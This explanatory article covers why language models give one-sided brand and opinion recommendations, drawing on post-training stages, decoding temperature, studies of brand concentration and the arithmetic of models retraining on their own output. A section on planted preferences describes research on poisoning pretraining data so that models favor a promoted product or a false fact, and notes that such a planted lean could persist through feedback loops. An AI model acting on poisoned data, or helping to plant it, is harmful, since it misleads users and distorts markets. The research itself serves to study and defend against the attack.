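The effect of fine-tuning on survey answers depended on the number of examples. Fine-tuning on a small number raised the best-balanced model's ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four models stayed within 10 percent of the human level on all three surveys. Fine-tuning on the human programs also moved the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

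A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model leans the right way, because a model that favors B by 60 to 40 has the same ratio as one that favors A by 60 to 40. But the finding does show that fine-tuning on some data doesn't narrow a model.

### How much of the blame belongs to preference training

Preference training can turn a small leaning into a near certainty, but it isn't necessary for this. The Mistral assistant became one-sided without RLHF, and in the Think version of Olmo 3, nearly all the loss of variety came before DPO. In OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO did cause a substantial further loss, but fine-tuning had already changed both models.

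Because the training stages run in sequence, it is uncertain how much each one contributes to the leaning. A late stage may have little effect because an earlier one left it nothing to remove, or a large effect because an earlier one made the model easy to push. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains that a stage's own effect can't be separated from the effects of earlier stages using a single training sequence. It therefore compares five sequences, including DPO before reinforcement learning and after it, and usually keeps the data balanced until the last stage. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (August 2026) still described it as unclear whether models' answers start to converge in preference training or earlier.

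The choice of preference training method may matter less than the data and rewards. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, DPO reduced one fine-tuned model's branching factor from 2.35 to 2.17, and PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, reduced it to 2.19. Similar results are expected because the two methods have the same optimum. Switching methods would not help the shoe publisher if raters still scored articles on A slightly higher and β stayed small.

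With an open model, the publisher could test each explanation by running the same prompt at a temperature of 1 on the base model and on every later checkpoint. A jump from 60 to 95 percent after fine-tuning would point to the example articles, and a jump after DPO would point to the comparisons. Developers of commercial assistants rarely release those checkpoints, so their customers usually can't tell which stage made the model one-sided.

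## How one-sided brand and opinion answers are in practice

Customers can test how one-sided a commercial assistant is, without access to its training, by asking it the same question hundreds of times and counting the answers. Researchers have done this with opinions, brands and simulated shopping trips. Some tests produced the same answer every time, while others produced lists of brands that almost never repeated. Much of the difference comes from whether the researchers asked for a single choice or a list, and from how much they told the model about the buyer.

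### Opinions and forced choices

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) put 36 questions on topics such as politics, gender and numbers to eight models from 2024. They asked each question 30 times in separate conversations, repeated this ten times, and shuffled the order of the options. They used each provider's default temperature, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.

When asked for a random digit at its default temperature of 0.7, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70 percent of the time. The researchers then asked it for a random digit and for a random choice between Trump and Biden, 1,000 times at each of three temperatures. At 0, the digit was always 7. At 1.5, it was 7 roughly 40 percent of the time, still four times as often as in a fair draw. GPT-4o chose Biden almost every time at 0 and more than half the time at 1.5.

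Questions about preferences gave even more one-sided results, with GPT-4o giving its most common answer 89 percent of the time on average. When asked to vote in the 2024 US presidential election, it consistently chose Biden. But each prompt required the model to pick one of the listed options. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant might discuss both candidates or decline to choose, so these figures probably overstate how one-sided its political answers would be.

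The answers became less one-sided when Vo and colleagues repeated a question within a single conversation, with the model's earlier answers in its context. On random choices among four options, the share of GPT-4o's most frequent answer fell from 77 to 29 percent, close to the ideal 25. On preference questions it fell only from 89 to 68 percent, and the votes for Biden didn't change. Vo and colleagues interpret an answer that persists in this way as a real preference, but the model could also be staying consistent with its earlier replies.

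In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that models' mix of opinions differed substantially from that of US demographic groups, even when prompts steered the models toward a particular group (described in Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*). The later survey test by Jang and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-4o, which often gave one persona the same answer in all 50 repetitions.

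Different models can be one-sided in different directions. Huang and colleagues had nine open-weight models write out the probability that a traveler would choose each of 300 US airports, repeating each request up to 20 times at a temperature of 0.2. Each model's top airports settled after a few repetitions, while the unlikely ones kept changing. The models agreed little with one another. Llama models of different sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, had the same top five airports in fewer than 13 percent of cases. Switching to another size of Llama shifted the probabilities more than changing the traveler's description or the wording did. The study measured only stated probabilities, and a model's actual choices can be much more one-sided than the probabilities it states.

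### One real brand among invented ones

The most extreme brand result comes from a skincare test by Chu and Hou, in which GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash chose between one real brand and nine invented ones with identical specifications. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, which were run in English and Chinese at a temperature of 0.7. They also recommended the real brand every time in a smaller test with USB-C cables and batteries.

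A small difference between the products ended this dominance. Chu and Hou estimate that an invented brand would win half the time if its customer rating were 0.075 stars higher. With the smallest rating advantage in the test, the invented brand won 92 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83 percent with Gemini and 22 percent with Claude. When it had clearly better specifications, it won about 97 percent of the time. Even when the specifications were identical, adding a made-up claim of clinical evidence to the marketing copy raised an invented brand's win rate from about 4 percent to 73 percent.

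The brand name therefore worked mainly as a tiebreaker. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, found a much smaller advantage when models had full product pages to compare. They asked four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to rank five pages from real companies. On one page, they replaced the brand and product names with invented ones and left everything else the same. Over 24 questions, that page's average rank worsened from 3.21 to 3.65, less than half a position.

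Being recognizable seems to have mattered more than being famous. When the product names on the pages were invented, a less popular real brand ranked 0.19 positions higher than an invented brand, but a better-known real brand did not rank significantly higher than the less popular one. The two studies are compatible because Chu and Hou used identical descriptions, so the models could distinguish the products only by name, while the pages in Monaco and colleagues' test differed in many other ways.

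### The same five drills, and lists that never repeat

Most people who ask for a recommendation don't supply a list of products. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* tested six models with prompts that named only the kind of product wanted, such as a cordless drill, and asked for up to five brands. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, all with web search off. Each model answered 40 times per product.

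Each list of drills could hold only five brands, and all 240 lists contained the same five: DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi. Craftsman and Black+Decker, both large brands, never appeared. The order of the five varied somewhat, but DeWalt consistently ranked highest.

A study by SparkToro and Gumshoe.ai seems to have found the opposite. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, hundreds of volunteers ran 12 prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search a total of 2,961 times. The prompts asked for recommendations of things like chef's knives, headphones and cancer hospitals. When the volunteers repeated a prompt, ChatGPT and Google each returned the same set of brands less than 1 percent of the time, and in the same order less than 0.1 percent of the time.

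Yet certain brands kept coming up. In one part of the study, 142 people wrote their own prompts asking for headphones for a traveling relative. The prompts shared little wording, but Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple appeared in 55 to 77 percent of the 994 responses. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports that some hospitals, agencies and consumer brands appeared in 60 to 90 percent of answers.

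A model's list of brands can change almost every time even if the model has stable favorites. Suppose ten brands each have a 60 percent chance of appearing in an answer, independently of the others. The probability that two answers both include or both omit a given brand is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The probability that the two lists are identical is 0.52^10, or about 0.14 percent.

The drill prompt also limited the list to five brands, while the volunteers' answers ranged from two or three names to more than ten, and this difference in length alone prevents many matches. The volunteers kept their usual settings, so differences between their accounts may explain some of the variation. Gumshoe.ai has a possible conflict of interest because it sells tools that track how AI systems mention brands, although the finding that rankings are unstable does little to help sell them.

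Neither press report includes how often each brand came first. That figure would matter most to the shoe publisher, because an article that recommends one shoe needs only the top name. A model could put brand A first every time and still never repeat a list if the names below it kept changing.

### Web search, personas and wording

Monaco and colleagues tested whether web search, which gives a model information beyond its training data, helps lesser-known brands. They collected 19,200 answers to Italian shopping questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance and travel, running each question ten times per condition on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. Brands in the most popular fifth had a clear advantage but far from a monopoly, appearing 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

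Web search did not reduce popular brands' advantage. A brand that Italians looked up ten times as often on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with search off, and in 0.89 more with search on. One reason may be that GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote brand names into its first search query. In travel, that query already included the brand's name for 45 percent of the mentions of the most popular brands, compared with 7 percent for the least popular. The comparison between search on and search off is weaker for Gemini, which searched in only 44 percent of the calls that allowed it.

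Search can still make individual answers differ. In the same study, two answers to one question shared more brands when the model used similar search queries for both. If the queries change from run to run, some of the brands will change too, even though popular brands keep the same average advantage.

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* reports little connection between recommendations and popularity, measured mainly by how readily a brand comes to consumers' minds. This seems to contradict Monaco and colleagues, but they measured popularity by Google searches. When the paper's researchers also looked at Google searches, they found that search interest was the best predictor of a brand's prominence in the lists.

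Details about the buyer change the recommendations more than web search does. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) tested this in May 2026 with commercial prompts such as "best CRM software" (software for managing customers). They began each prompt with one of ten buyer descriptions, such as the owner of a small business in London, and ran each combination ten times at a constant temperature. They compared two sets of recommended brands by dividing the number of brands that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one. A value of 1 means the sets are identical.

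| Model | Overlap for the same buyer | Overlap for different buyers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning effort | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning effort | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning effort | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The overlap was only about half even for the same buyer, and it fell further when the buyer changed. This mostly affected mid-sized brands, up to 75 percent of which changed from one buyer to another, while recommendations of category leaders were 80 percent consistent. The Claude figures come from four prompts instead of eight, so the gap between the two companies' models is uncertain.

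Describing a need can also bring back a brand that models leave out when the prompt is short. Craftsman went from none of the drill lists to 35 percent of them when the prompts described a buyer and a project, while L.L.Bean went from none of the hiking jacket lists to only 5 percent. When the prompts used language from the brands' own marketing, Craftsman appeared in 81 percent of lists and L.L.Bean in 89 percent, so the models evidently knew both brands.

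Monaco and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect. Adding a buyer description lowered the advantage of popular brands by 9 to 18 percent, and one of the three reductions was not statistically significant. So if the shoe publisher generated a thousand articles for a thousand different runners, they would probably mention more brands than a thousand articles from one short prompt, but the market leader might still appear in most of them.

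### Agents that shop and write software

An AI agent that makes purchases has to choose one product, so its answer lacks the variety of a long list. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store and had agents choose one of eight products for a shopper with no particular requirements, shuffling the products' positions between trials. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it about 25 percent of the time. The Amazon Basics and Arrow staplers never sold.

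In a second experiment, the researchers randomly varied prices, ratings, positions and labels. They fitted the agents' choices with a formula of the same form as softmax, so its coefficients are differences in log-odds. An extra tenth of a star raised the log-odds of choosing a product by 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.83 for GPT-4.1. A 60/40 leaning has log-odds of 0.405, so an extra tenth of a star for the less favoured product would reverse it.

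Position mattered even more for some agents. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen by 3.4 (an increase of 1.22 in log-odds). Instructions to ignore position did little to change this. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top and shifted sales between products. A 45 percent share can therefore be an average over page layouts, and the agent's choice on any one layout may be much more predictable.

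Coding agents also choose products when they decide which tools a project will use. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests that named no tools, across four kinds of project. Amplifying's *Tech Directory* lists the choices. For automatically testing and releasing code, Claude Code chose GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 cases. For payments, it chose Stripe in 64 of 70 cases and wrote its own solution in the other six.

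These shares are as high as 94 percent, but part of the concentration may be justified, because a tool can suit a project better if it works with the project's programming language or existing services. Amplifying reports that the agent often picked different hosting services for different projects, such as Vercel for one framework and Railway for Python. Its choices were 76 percent stable on average across five wordings of the same request. The type of project thus affected the choice more than the phrasing did.

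### Planted preferences

People can also deliberately create a leaning by planting text in a model's training data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 0.1 percent planted text. Some of the text favored one product over a competitor, and some favored a false fact over a true one. The planted preferences were still measurable after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

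To measure this, the researchers mostly compared probabilities instead of generating text. They counted a success if the model gave a prewritten reply favoring the planted option a higher probability than one favoring its rival. Like greedy decoding, this measure depends only on which option is more probable, so a small shift in probability can reverse the result and a larger one can leave it unchanged.

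In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of comparison on smaller models and measured how much of the effect survived fine-tuning. They tested preferences between three pairs of competing companies. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that favored the company promoted in the planted text. Planted text again made up 0.1 percent of the pretraining data.

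| Model size | Base model, no planted text | Base model, planted text | Fine-tuned, no planted text | Fine-tuned, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 55.3 | 73.9 | 56.5 | 63.9 |
| 260 million | 53.3 | 73.0 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5 | 71.5 | 51.3 | 54.0 |

Planted text raised the base models' scores by about 20 points at every size. Supervised fine-tuning on clean data then removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of it, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

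This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, in which any measurable effect counted as persistent. Graf and colleagues' largest model still had a difference of 2.6 points. The studies also used different fine-tuning data, and only the earlier one included DPO. Commercial models are far larger than any of these and go through much more post-training, so neither study shows how much of a planted preference would survive in them.

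These scores count only which reply is more probable, so a score can return to normal even if the probabilities haven't. After fine-tuning, a planted brand might still be more probable than it was before it was planted, but less probable than its rival.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) tracked how models' answers changed as they were trained further on false statements. A model's preferred answer typically stayed the same for a long time and then flipped quickly, though the threshold effect could make a steady change in probability look just as sudden. In one example, the model's own answers changed from the correct "puck" to the planted "ball" in two question formats, but not in every format.

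### How much of the one-sidedness came from decoding

GPT-4o's random digits provide the clearest evidence on decoding, because the temperature changed while the model and prompt stayed the same. We can also run the temperature formula backward to estimate the model's own leaning. At a temperature of 0.7, the digit 7 made up 70 percent of the answers. Its share at a temperature of 1 depends on how the other nine digits divided the remaining 30 percent. The table shows the two extreme cases, treating the digit as a single draw.

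| Temperature | Observed share of 7 (percent) | If nine digits split the rest equally | If one digit had all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | not tested | 48 | 64 |
| 1.5 | about 40 | 32 | 60 |

GPT-4o's probability for 7 was therefore probably between 48 and 64 percent before decoding changed it. The 40 percent observed at a temperature of 1.5 also falls between the two extremes, as expected. Greedy decoding raised the probability to 100 percent, and the default temperature raised it to 70 percent. But even 48 percent is nearly five times the fair share, and that part of the bias came from the model.

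In the skincare test, decoding contributed much less. The invented brands won none of the 670 trials, which would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening if their combined share had averaged more than 0.45 percent. The real brand's share at a temperature of 0.7 was therefore probably at least 99.55 percent. Converting that share to a temperature of 1 gives at least 96 percent, even if the nine invented brands split the rest equally, which is a much stronger leaning than 60/40. This is an average over three models, two languages and four types of product, so the leaning could have been weaker in some of them.

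A low temperature is also unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's lists of drills. The model normally accepts a temperature other than 1 only with its reasoning turned off, and it named the same five brands in all 40 lists. Those brands must have been very likely to appear even before any user settings sharpened the probabilities. In the tests of planted preferences, decoding did not affect the main scores, because the researchers read the probabilities of the two replies directly from the model.

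## The arithmetic of training on sharpened text

If the thousand shoe articles go online and a later model trains on them, their sharpened proportions become its starting point. How fast A's share then grows and where it stops depend mostly on the temperature and on how much human text later models also train on.

### The simplest loop

Suppose a model writes articles at a temperature of T, and the next model trains on those articles alone and learns their proportions exactly. The articles have the first model's log-odds divided by T. The second model starts from there, and its own articles divide the log-odds by T again:

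log-odds after n rounds = original log-odds / T^n

At a temperature of 0.7, each round of training multiplies the log-odds by about 1.43. A 60 percent leaning toward A grows to 64, 70, 77, 84 and 92 percent over five rounds. At 0.9, the same leaning takes about twenty rounds to reach 97 percent. Temperatures above 1 shrink the log-odds, so A's share falls toward 50 percent.

The size of the original leaning affects only how quickly the text becomes one-sided. At temperature 0.7, a 60/40 leaning passes 95 percent in the sixth round and a 51/49 leaning passes it in the thirteenth. If leanings differ between prompts and each prompt's text affects only that prompt, every prompt eventually settles on the answer it favored at the start. The shares across the whole collection then match what greedy decoding would have given at the start.

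Research on language evolution had already found a similar pattern. In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modeled a chain of learners, each of whom infers a language from a few examples produced by the previous one. The learners had a slight built-in preference for regular languages. Griffiths and Kalish had earlier proved that learners who choose a language at random, in proportion to its probability given the examples, eventually reproduce the built-in preference exactly. Learners who always choose the most probable language exaggerate it. In one case, completely regular languages started with 2.3 percent of the probability under the built-in preference and ended up with 58 percent when each learner saw ten examples, or 84 percent when each saw three.

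Kirby (2017) reports in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* that in this kind of model the strength of the preference did not affect the final result, as long as there was some preference. The same is true of the simple loop at any temperature below 1.

### Random drift at a temperature of 1

At a temperature of 1, A's expected share stays at 60 percent, but the actual share varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points in batches of a thousand articles. The next model learns the share in its batch, and nothing pulls the share back toward 60 percent.

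According to Xie and Hu, if the loop includes no human text, all the probability eventually goes to one option, and each option's chance of being that one equals its original probability. A would therefore take over in 60 percent of such loops and B in 40 percent. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) also finds that training only on synthetic text always leads to collapse in models that sample without bias.

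This drift is much slower than sharpening. With a thousand articles per round, one brand takes over after about 1,350 rounds on average. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the steady loss of information to using the same amount of data in every round. If the batch doubled each round instead, the random changes would shrink so quickly that their combined standard deviation would never exceed about 2.2 points.

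### Adding human text

Real training data also contains text by people. If s is the synthetic share, the fraction of the relevant text that earlier models wrote, then

next share = (1 − s) × human share + s × sharpened share

The sharpened share is A's share of the articles that the current model writes. With 60 percent of human recommendations for A, a temperature of 0.7 and an s of 0.5, A's share rises to 62 percent in the first round and eventually settles near 66 percent, where the human text lowers it as much as sharpening raises it. The table shows where A's share settles when it starts at 60 percent.

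| Temperature | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 on average |
| 0.9 | 60 | 61 | 81 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 61 | 66 | 94 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 75 | 96 | 100 |
| 0 (greedy) | 68 | 80 | 96 | 100 |

At a temperature of 0.7, replacing half of the human text with synthetic text (s = 0.5) raises the model's probability of recommending A by only 6 points, but replacing 90 percent (s = 0.9) raises it by 34. The model's articles are more one-sided than its probabilities because decoding sharpens them once more. The articles recommend A 72 percent of the time when s is 0.5 and 98 percent when s is 0.9. With greedy decoding and an s of 0.2, the model gives A a probability of only 68 percent, but every article recommends it.

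A favorite with many small rivals gains much more. Suppose human writers recommend one brand 20 percent of the time and sixteen others 5 percent each. At a temperature of 0.7 and an s of 0.5, the model's probability for the favorite settles at about 46 percent, and 73 percent of the model's articles recommend it.

The relevant s is the share in text about the specific question, not in the web as a whole. If people rarely write about a particular kind of shoe, a thousand generated articles could make up most of a later model's training text about it.

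### When an even split becomes unstable

Now suppose that human writers recommend A and B equally often, and that chance puts the model slightly off balance, with A at 50 percent plus a small amount d. Near an even split, sharpening multiplies d by 1/T. Only a fraction s of the next model's training text comes from the model, so the next model's imbalance is

(s / T) × d

If s is smaller than T, the imbalance shrinks each round until the model returns to 50/50, and if s is larger, the imbalance grows. At a temperature of 0.7 and an s of 0.9, each round multiplies a small imbalance by about 1.29, and the loop ends with one brand, determined by chance, at about 93 percent.

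When s is no larger than T, the loop settles at the same point for a given human share, wherever it starts. When s is larger, the result can depend on the starting point. Suppose again that 60 percent of human recommendations are for A, with a temperature of 0.7 and an s of 0.9. If the first model gives A more than about 46 percent, the loop settles at 94 percent for A. Below that, it settles at about 9 percent, even though most human writers prefer A. Someone who planted enough text to push A below 46 percent could therefore stop planting it and still keep B ahead.

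Greedy decoding makes this possible with far less synthetic text. When s is 0.2, A's probability settles at 68 percent if A starts ahead and at 48 percent if B does. In the second case, every generated article recommends B. With this human share, the trap exists whenever s is above one sixth.

With more than two brands, an even split still becomes unstable when s exceeds T, but a brand that already leads can keep its lead at a lower s. For example, if human writers recommend seventeen brands equally often, each brand's even share is about 6 percent. At a temperature of 0.5 and an s of 0.4, a brand that starts at 10 percent grows to about 38 percent if the others split the remainder equally at the start.

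### Preference training inside the loop

A temperature of 1 doesn't protect the loop if developers also give each new model preference training. If raters favor typical text, the sharpening exponent for each round is γ/T instead of 1/T:

log-odds after n rounds = original log-odds × (γ/T)^n

An even split now becomes unstable when s is larger than T/γ. With a γ of 2 and a temperature of 1, the loop behaves as it would at a temperature of 0.5 without preference training. Over three rounds of training on purely synthetic text, a 60 percent leaning grows to 69, then 84, then 96 percent. If half the training text is human, the loop settles where each model learns a 75 percent share for A before preference training and recommends A in 90 percent of its articles afterward. If the temperature is also lowered to 0.7, an even split becomes unstable when s is larger than 0.35. The γ of 2 is only an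 illustration, for a single choice of brand.

A constant reward gap adds the same amount to the log-odds in each round instead of multiplying them. If articles on A score 0.05 higher and β is 0.1, each round adds 0.5. At a temperature of 1, with no preference for typical text and no human text, A's share rises from 60 percent to 71, 80, 87, 92 and 95 over five rounds. If the raters prefer B by the same amount, the original leaning reverses in the first round.

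### Text that accumulates

So far each model has trained on a new batch of text, but old pages usually stay online. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, analyzed a loop in which every output joins a growing dataset and the model retrains on all of it. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model chooses from a finite set of possible outputs, which can be words, sentences or broader categories.
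- The dataset starts with a fixed amount of outside text, and each round adds a limited number of the model's own outputs.
- Retraining reproduces the proportions in the dataset to within a small error.
- Decoding keeps the options in the same order and consistently widens the differences between them, narrows them or leaves them unchanged. Ordinary temperature satisfies this condition.

The outcome depends on whether the temperature is below, at or above 1:

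- **Below 1:** With high probability, most outputs nearly disappear and a few dominate. As the training error approaches zero, a single output takes over from almost any starting point.
- **At 1:** The proportions drift only a limited distance, provided that the training errors average out to zero. A larger original dataset reduces the drift.
- **Above 1:** Some outputs may nearly disappear, and the rest approach equal shares.

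A temperature even slightly different from 1 therefore eventually erases the original proportions.

For two brands and exact learning, this loop is a well-known problem in probability theory. Each brand is a bin and each article is a ball. Every new ball goes into a bin with probability proportional to the number of balls already there, raised to the power 1/T. Oliveira notes in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* that other researchers had proposed such a process as a model of competing products. When the power is above 1, one bin eventually receives every new ball. When it is exactly 1, the shares settle at random values. If the original dataset has a thousand articles, the final share then has a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points around its starting value of 60 percent. A loop that replaces its text, rather than adding to it, has that much random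 variation after a single round.

Keeping old text also slows sharpening. If each round adds as many articles as the original dataset contained, A's share after five rounds at a temperature of 0.7 is 67 percent, compared with 92 percent when new articles replace old ones. If the model adds only a few articles at a time, the dataset has to grow about ninetyfold before A reaches 90 percent. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan et al., 2025) reports a similarly gradual decline in model quality when models trained on fixed-size samples from an accumulating dataset.

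Oliveira's results show that when the power is above 1, a bin that starts with 52 percent of a large number of balls will almost certainly never fall to 51 percent. But if there are few balls at the start, a clear winner can take a long time to emerge. At temperature T, the chance that the losing bin still has a substantial share after n balls shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − 1/T). A tenfold larger dataset therefore reduces that chance by a factor of only 2.7 at a temperature of 0.7, and 1.3 at 0.9.

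Marchi and colleagues predict that unless someone preserves a copy of the internet from before generative models, the web will eventually become useless as training data. The theorem supports this only in the long run, and only if models keep adding text while human writers add little. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) examines a version in which batch size changes over time, which is closer to how the web grows.

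### How much human text is enough

The 2024 theorem still holds if a limited amount of outside text arrives in each round, because the proof can treat its effect as part of the training error. With larger amounts, that error is too big for the theorem to be informative. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, extend the model to a steady supply of human text. They use μ for the number of new human texts per new synthetic text, so s is 1/(1 + μ). The shares then change at the rate

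sharpened share − current share + μ × (human share − current share)

plus a training error. Without the error, this rate is zero exactly when the current share equals (1 − s) times the human share plus s times the sharpened share. A loop that keeps its old text therefore has the same resting points as one that replaces it, and only takes longer to reach them. The percentages in the table for s below 1 apply to both.

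The 2026 paper proves that enough human text makes the loop settle close to a single resting point. If the model learns the proportions exactly, the threshold is approximately

μ = 2 / (T × δ × m)

where δ is the smallest human share of any option and m is the smallest share at the resting point. In the shoe example, both are about 0.4. At a temperature of 0.7, the formula therefore requires about 18 human articles for each synthetic one, or an s of about 5 percent. A's share would then settle within a quarter of a point of 60 percent.

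This amount is sufficient but not necessary. In the simple loop with two brands, there is a single resting point whenever s is at most 0.7, which requires only 0.43 human articles per synthetic one. That point can still be far from the human share. At an s of 0.7, A's probability settles well above 60 percent.

The guarantee also becomes impractical when some options are rare. If the favorite has a 20 percent share and sixteen rivals have 5 percent each, the guarantee requires about 1,140 human texts per synthetic one. If the rarest option had a human share of one in a million, it would require about 3 trillion.

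An earlier analysis by Gharesifard and Tabuada had suggested that less human text would do, but it used ordinary straight-line distance to compare distributions. That distance becomes misleading with many options. Suppose there are 10,000 possible outputs, and one model chooses equally among half of them while another chooses equally among the other half. They never produce the same output, yet the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. Marchi and colleagues use the Fisher-Rao distance instead, which for two distributions p and q is

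arccos(Σ √(p_i × q_i))

This gives the two models the maximum distance, π/2, however many outputs there are. For the error under this stricter measure to shrink in proportion to the number of options, the 2026 paper suggests increasing μ slightly faster than the number of options to the power 2.5. Ten times as many options would require over 300 times as much human text per synthetic text. The paper concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than the earlier analysis implied, but its threshold is only a sufficient condition, so smaller amounts may still work.

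### Filtering

Developers rarely train on everything they collect, and filtering can change the proportions in either direction. If a filter keeps a fraction a of the articles on A and a fraction b of those on B, it multiplies the odds of A by a/b. At a temperature of 0.7, a 60 percent leaning toward A produces 64 percent of articles on A, and discarding about 16 percent of those articles would bring the share back to 60 percent.

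However, using the same filter in every round would not keep A's share there. If the share were 61 percent instead, sharpening and filtering together would produce 61.4 percent, and the gap would widen from then on. Without human text, the filter has to change with the current share.

Some filters are meant to reduce s instead. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes giving more weight to text that a detector rates as likely to be human-written. If half the text is synthetic and a filter removes 80 percent of that half but no human text, s falls from 0.5 to 0.17. At a temperature of 0.7, A's share then settles at 61 percent instead of 66.

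*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) found that even imperfect checks on synthetic data can prevent collapse in matrix calculations and news summaries. But on a question of taste, every article in a one-sided collection could pass a quality check.

### Several models with different leanings

The web contains text from many models, some of which may lean toward B. Suppose one model gives A 60 percent and another gives A 40 percent, both write at a temperature of 0.7, and neither trains on human text. If each trains on an equal mix of both models' articles, their leanings cancel and both move to 50/50. But that split is unstable, so a chance imbalance will eventually push both models toward the same brand. The models would keep their opposite leanings only if each took more than 85 percent of its training text from its own output.

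In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyze larger networks in which each model has its own human data and trains on chosen amounts of the others' output. They find that exchanging synthetic data makes the models more alike. A network near a resting point returns to it after a small disturbance if the disturbance shrinks as it passes from model to model. Whether it shrinks depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and which models train on which. The analysis assumes that models sample without a temperature, and the experiments used images and simple numerical data, so the results don't directly predict what sharpening would do to a network of language models.

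*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) similarly finds that interacting models can still stabilize if each round includes enough real data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) finds that such interaction can help as well as harm.

Mixing models doesn't guarantee a fair average of their biases. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* cites language-evolution research by Navarro and colleagues, who found that when learners with different biases shared one chain, the stronger biases prevailed.

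### Imperfect learning of proportions

The loop also assumes that each model learns the proportions in its data exactly. If each model instead overestimates A's share by one percentage point, that share rises by about ten points in ten rounds at a temperature of 1 with no human text. With human text, the total error levels off at the error per round divided by 1 − s, which is two points when s is 0.5 and ten points when s is 0.9.

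Such errors may consistently favor the same option. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, argue that a model's built-in tendencies, such as a preference for simple or frequent patterns, act like the learners' preferences in the language-evolution models. Training in a loop then amplifies these tendencies. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* also finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. So even at a temperature of 1, a loop could gradually replace the 60/40 split in the original data with whatever split the models learn most easily.

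## Retraining experiments with different decoding methods

Several research groups have run such loops with real models, retraining them on their own output for 5 to 90 rounds. The results mostly support the arithmetic's conclusion that searching for the most likely output distorts later models more than random sampling does. But only two groups compared decoding methods inside the loop, and most measured something other than a simple leaning.

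### Nurses, doctors and quotation marks

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022), an early study, examined what happens when people publish a model's outputs and developers later collect them as training data. Google researchers had already started watermarking their translation system's output so that they could avoid training on it.

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate the problem with photos of women who work in healthcare. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which is which. A model that labels every new photo "nurse" makes the fewest mistakes, with one in three labels wrong. But if people post the photos with those labels and the next model trains on them, the share of photos labeled "nurse" in the data grows. A model that labels a random two thirds of the photos "nurse" gets four in nine wrong, but it keeps that share at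 two thirds.

They also prove a limit on how far a loop can drift. In each round, people add m new examples and the model adds k, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. The calibration error, δ, is the most by which a model's outputs can differ from the proportions in its own training data. If δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows, then after any number of rounds

difference from the human share ≤ ((m + k) / m) × δ

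The factor (m + k)/m is 2 when the model supplies half of the new examples and 5 when it supplies 80 percent. For two brands at a temperature of 0.7, δ, the most that sharpening can add to any share, is about 8 percentage points. When half the new text is synthetic, a brand's share in the articles can therefore never end up more than 2 × 8 = 16 points from the human share. In the shoe example it settles 12 points above the human share. Greedy decoding has a δ of almost 50 points, so the limit is about 100 points, which any share would satisfy.

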